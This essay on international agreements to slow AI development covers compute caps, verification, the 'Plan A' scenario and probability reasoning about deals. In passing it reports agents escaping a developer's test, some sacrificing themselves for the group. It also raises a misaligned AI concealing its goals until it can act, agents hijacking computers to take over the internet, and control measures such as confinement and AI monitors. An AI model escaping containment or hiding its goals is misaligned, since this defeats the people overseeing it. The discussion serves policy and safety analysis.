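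The danger of a weak agreement depends on why it is weak. A strict ban without inspectors gives governments a reason to hide violations and leaves nobody to find them, which was the problem with the Biological Weapons Convention. An agreement can also be weak because it requires little, such as notice of large training runs or a compute cap higher than any developer plans to reach. Hardly anyone would hide training runs to avoid those requirements, and inspectors could use the agreement to register chips and gain experience. Its main risk is that politicians will treat the problem as solved.

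Invented numbers can again show how much a weak agreement would have to reduce the chance of a stronger one before signing it became a mistake. Suppose waiting gives a 20% chance of a strong agreement that removes 40 points of risk, an average reduction of 8 points. A weak agreement signed now removes 5 points until a strong one replaces it. Signing is better unless it cuts the chance of a strong agreement below about 9%, less than half the original 20%. If the weak agreement instead adds 5 points of risk because it leads to secret programmes, signing makes sense only if it raises the chance of a strong agreement to at least 29%.

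On these numbers, an undemanding agreement that inspectors can check is better than an ambitious one that they can't. MIRI's suggestion of starting with promises and notification fits this, though none of its early steps would by itself stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

Waiting also has drawbacks, since algorithms keep improving and unregistered chips keep accumulating. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. If governments wait for that point, they may not agree that it has arrived until AI has become even more dangerous. The project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but all would start moderate pacing now to learn how to do it.

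*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that an absolute pause could come too early, freezing AI at a stage when safety work achieves relatively little. It also argues that pausing and then resuming might even leave less time during the most dangerous period, because chips and ideas that accumulate during the pause could make progress faster afterwards. The essay argues for limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. Such limits take longer to prepare than a simple stop, because somebody has to measure what companies are doing and decide when to adjust.

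Governments that pass up a weak agreement now to wait for a strong one could still end up with a weak one, written in a hurry, if they don't prepare while they wait. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that it would be a blunder to pause and then restart in a worse position, but expects governments to try to slow AI soon anyway, perhaps after more accidents or because the speed of progress frightens them. If nobody has worked out how to do this by then, Leicht expects policymakers to adopt a flawed mechanism.

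## Conditions that must be shown separately

Even if the United States and China signed a limit on training compute and inspectors confirmed that both were complying, the agreement could make no one safer. A full case for an agreement has to establish five things besides the ability of states to make one, and any of them could be false even if the others were true.

| Condition | What would show it | How it could fail anyway |
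| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous abilities still take large training runs | Regular measurements of the smallest run that produces a given ability | Inspectors account for every large cluster, and someone trains a dangerous model on a small one |
| Enough other states join | Commitments from chip suppliers and from countries with large data centres | Both powers comply, and developers move to a country outside the deal |
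| People use the time to reduce the risk | Safety methods that pass tests their inventors didn't design | The deal holds for ten years while safety research stalls |
| The controls don't concentrate power dangerously | Courts, legislatures or rivals that can overrule whoever runs the controls | Inspections work well, and a leader uses them against opponents |
| Development can resume safely | A test for restarting that governments agree in advance and that some models fail | Research goes well, but the deal expires before it is finished |

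### How much compute, and how many countries

Researchers could test whether dangerous abilities still need large training runs by choosing an ability that already worries people, such as finding security flaws as well as Mythos Preview did in April 2026. Each year they would record the least compute used to train a model with that ability. They could then estimate roughly how long a given compute limit could keep the ability scarce. The results would be weaker evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has built. Developers copying an existing ability can also learn from the model that had it first, so reaching a new one may take more compute than these measurements suggest.

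*Plan A by AI 2040* argues that secret projects would fail, but its argument rests on guesses about this quantity that it describes as plausible but uncertain. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that this gives the plan a time limit. Once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and governments that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal. He thinks some cheap measures would delay that point, but that preventing it entirely might take a general economic slowdown or measures that seem authoritarian.

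The compute needed also affects how many countries have to join. Alexander says that including countries other than the United States and China "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI. Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. Alexander may be right about who could build a frontier model today, but some of these countries could withhold chips or the machines that make them. If dangerous training became cheap, many more countries would matter.

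Other countries might also want better terms than the scenario gives them. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a business consultant's guide to the scenario, reports that every American adult would receive $45,000 in 2032 from fees on computing power and robots, rising to about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere would receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. The scenario describes this gap as "a concession to political reality" rather than as fair. A Dutch or South Korean government with something the two powers needed would presumably ask for more.

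### What to do with the extra time

When the 2023 open letter called for a six-month halt, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense. He wrote in September 2026 that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents in the world and weren't capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. Slowing down to study alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

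Amodei now describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July gave researchers plenty to study, since some of the agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Amodei also worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An extra year or two would therefore come when researchers have useful models to study and an urgent reason to study them.

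This is a good argument about laboratory research, but some uses of the time did not require capable models. Since 2023, governments could have been registering chips and developing inspection equipment, some of which Scher and Thiergart expected to take two to five years. Amodei himself gives public deliberation as a reason to slow down now, but that could also have happened in 2023. None of this strictly required developers to stop training, though a pause would have left less to catch up with.

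If more capable models are always better to study, the argument also favours waiting until the last moment when slowing down could still help, and nobody knows when that is. Someone in 2028 could say that the models of 2026 were too simple to teach researchers much. Amodei could reply that deception and hacking are the behaviours that matter most, and that models now show them. That seems a reasonable point at which to start slowing down, but it doesn't settle how long the slowdown should last.

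The AI Futures Project thinks the agreement should last many years. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Kokotajlo gave the fullest explanation in his July interview with 80,000 Hours (summarised and excerpted in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). His main worry is that failures can stay hidden. A capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that it had them and conceal them until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on finding each fault in a test and then fixing it.

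Kokotajlo also thinks that delays add up. Developers may change their basic methods several times before they reach superintelligence, with many training runs each time, and may have to stop and redo some of the work. Safety measures can also add time, for example if a safer model takes longer to train. He compares this to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive.

Kokotajlo thinks even a decade of alignment research probably wouldn't be enough if only people did it. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, as good as human ones and thinking 100 times as fast, could finish the research in a few years, provided they were aligned and not deceiving anyone. But developers would need to solve much of the alignment problem first to get such assistants. Alexander says Plan A would get round this by keeping the AIs in data centres they can't escape, having AIs from other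 companies and countries watch them, and getting useful work out of them before anyone fully trusts them.

How much safety work people do each year may matter more than the number of years. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates for Plan A and for a race at nearly full speed:

| | Race | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over | about 1 year | about 6 years |
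| Safety research (researcher-years) | 200 | 1 million |
| Computing power for safety (H100-equivalent-years) | 500,000 | 100 billion |
| Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | 25% | 72% |

Under Plan A, developers have six times as long but do 5,000 times as much safety research. If they had six years and kept doing 200 researcher-years of safety work annually, they would do 1,200 in all, about a thousandth of the Plan A total. Lifland has little confidence in the precise figures, but the shortfall would still be large if they were wrong by a factor of ten. An agreement that only limits training compute would leave the additional safety work voluntary.

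Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver needs to stop rather than just slow down. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but decided after the November essay that 85 was more accurate. Slowing down makes development safer only if researchers can see the danger in time to stop. Amodei thinks current models let researchers see a good deal, whereas Kokotajlo thinks the worst faults may stay invisible.

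An experiment could help settle this. One team would train a hidden fault into a model, and another would look for it without knowing what it was. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, Amodei's year or two would look more plausible. If it succeeded less often, the case for many years would be stronger. Even good results would be imperfect evidence, because planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

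Neither side has shown how long the work would take. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Kokotajlo's figures are guesses too, and he isn't sure that his plan allows enough time. Overall, he thinks people will not solve these problems before they need to.

### Who controls the controls, and who restarts

Either an agreement or a race could concentrate power. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies race and somehow manage to align their AIs, a tiny group of people, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Kokotajlo points out that superintelligence would be extremely useful to a president who wanted to become dictator at home, whereas nuclear weapons can't easily be used for that. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research is meant to prevent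 such a concentration of power by showing outsiders what values companies give their models and helping other companies and countries catch up.

This might spread power between countries without limiting it inside them. Friedman objects that the scenario neglects the possibility that AI would strengthen China's party-state. Séb Krier, an AI policy commentator, warned of expanding state power in the name of transparency, according to Hamamoto. The project replied that the US government already has strong powers over AI companies, and that transparency would let the public see how it used them.

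That reply works better for Plan A than for a ban on AI research. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, slowing progress tenfold with such a ban would take massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance. A government with such a system could use it to look for dissidents as well as forbidden algorithms. Judging the danger would require knowing who appoints the inspectors, what they may keep on file, and whether a leader could exempt a favoured project. Evidence that the inspectors had already obeyed a court ruling against them would be especially reassuring.

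Resuming development safely is a separate problem from using the pause well, because governments may restart for reasons unrelated to research. Under Plan A, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but only if the deal holds. The scenario ends with people handing over so much to AIs that shutting them down is no longer possible. A mistake in taking that step could be permanent, so the evidence for it has to be much stronger than the evidence for training a slightly better model. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens.

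If a deal collapsed, the race could also restart with more chips than before. *Plan A by AI 2040* says this might not make things worse, because researchers would also know more about alignment by then. That argument holds only if they had used the time under the deal to make progress on alignment.

### From a 3–15% chance to a lasting deal

Friedman reported a 3% to 15% chance of Plan A happening. According to Hamamoto, who rechecked the project's material in late October, that is the range across five of the six authors. Rodriguez and Cox give 5% to 20% for "Plan A (or something like it)". The looser wording may explain the difference, or some authors may have become more hopeful. Kokotajlo, for example, had moved from 15% to 18% by August.

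The project's 48% risk of collapse or serious impairment within ten years leaves a 52% chance that a deal lasts that long intact:

P(deal starts and lasts) = P(deal starts) × P(deal lasts | deal starts)

Multiplying the range of 3% to 15% by 52% gives about 1.6% to 7.8%. The newer range gives 2.6% to 10.4%.

These figures don't measure the chance that a deal does any good. Lifland's 72% chance of avoiding a takeover covers all attempts at Plan A, including those that later break down, so multiplying it by 7.8% would count the danger of collapse twice. If 52% of deals stay intact and all of those avoid a takeover, the other 48% must account for the remaining 20 percentage points. At least 42% of the broken or impaired deals would then avoid a takeover, compared with 25% for a race. The 52% and 72% estimates come from separate analyses and may not fit together exactly, but together they suggest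 that even a deal that breaks down can help.

A similar mistake is to multiply the chances of linked conditions as if they were independent. Four of the five conditions in the table at the start depend largely on what governments do. If each has a 70% chance, multiplying gives a 24% chance that all four hold. But suppose there is a 50% chance that governments take the danger seriously, and that each condition has a 95% chance if they do and a 45% chance if they don't. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is 43%, because they tend to hold or fail together.

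Links between conditions can also lower the odds that all of them hold. Strict controls on research would help keep dangerous training expensive, but they would also give a government more power that it could abuse. A deal designed to secure one condition may therefore be more likely to fail another. Estimating the probability of each condition on the assumption that the previous ones hold accounts for both kinds of link.

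People can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver's *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, or about 2% overall. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute that forecast, but a candidate who had survived four stages would surely have had better than even odds at the fifth.

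Long chains of conditions also tend to leave out other routes to an agreement. A compute agreement might begin with an American law that China chose to match, without a grand bargain. Anyone who breaks an agreement into conditions should also do this for the claim that a race will end well. For that to happen, developers would have to notice hidden faults, for example, and then hold back a valuable model while rivals released theirs.

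### Who has to prove what

Nobody can prove an agreement is feasible without making one, and a failed attempt wouldn't prove that every other attempt would fail. Much of the argument is therefore about which side has to prove its case. Lifland mainly wants to prevent anyone from developing AI that could threaten human existence until people know with high confidence how to do it safely, so developers would have to make the case for going ahead. Amodei starts from the belief that AI can be built safely, which leaves critics to make the case for stopping.

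The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare Plan A with the best existing plans rather than with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" that avoids hard choices. That is fair, but nobody had worked out the rival plans in as much detail. A day after the scenario appeared, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, called for similar scenarios for competing proposals, because abstract plans can hide difficulties and contradictions. Plan A's faults may be more visible than its rivals' partly because it is more detailed.

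How much anyone has to prove should also depend on what they want done. An attempt is worth making if:

chance of success > cost of trying / value of success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting deal would bring a benefit of 100, opening talks would mean a loss of 1, and halting American training before China agrees would mean a loss of 30. Talks are then worthwhile if they have more than a 1% chance of producing the deal, but the halt needs more than a 30% chance. A sceptic could therefore refute the case for the halt by showing that a deal is unlikely, but would have to show that it is almost impossible to refute the case for talks, which is much harder.

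Believing that a deal is impossible can also make one less likely. In the earlier example, a president had a 10% chance of trying for a deal and a 30% chance of succeeding if he tried, or 3% overall. If advisers who think talks are hopeless reduce the chance of an attempt to 2%, the chance of a deal falls to 0.6%. When no deal appears, the advisers will seem to have been right, even though the president never tried for one. The 30% chance of success might also fall, because few people will pay for inspection equipment for a treaty they don't expect.

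Pessimism can spread between governments too, at least if they are in a stag hunt. When the head of a leading American company calls a pause infeasible, Chinese officials have one more reason to expect the United States to race. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, asks people to advocate something "actually good" instead of the lesser evil, arguing that "if enough people do likewise, it can happen."

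Kokotajlo cites the Second World War to show how quickly rivals can change course. The Soviet Union had invaded Poland and Finland, and he describes it and the United States as basically enemies before they became allies. Their staffs then coordinated constantly, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. He imagines Plan A working similarly, with hundreds of officials on each side in continual contact. But the Soviet Union joined that alliance only after Germany invaded it, and optimism beforehand would not have brought it in. Optimism also can't raise the amount of compute that dangerous models need. If it led the United States to slow down alone in the mistaken belief that China would follow, the result could be worse than if nobody had tried.
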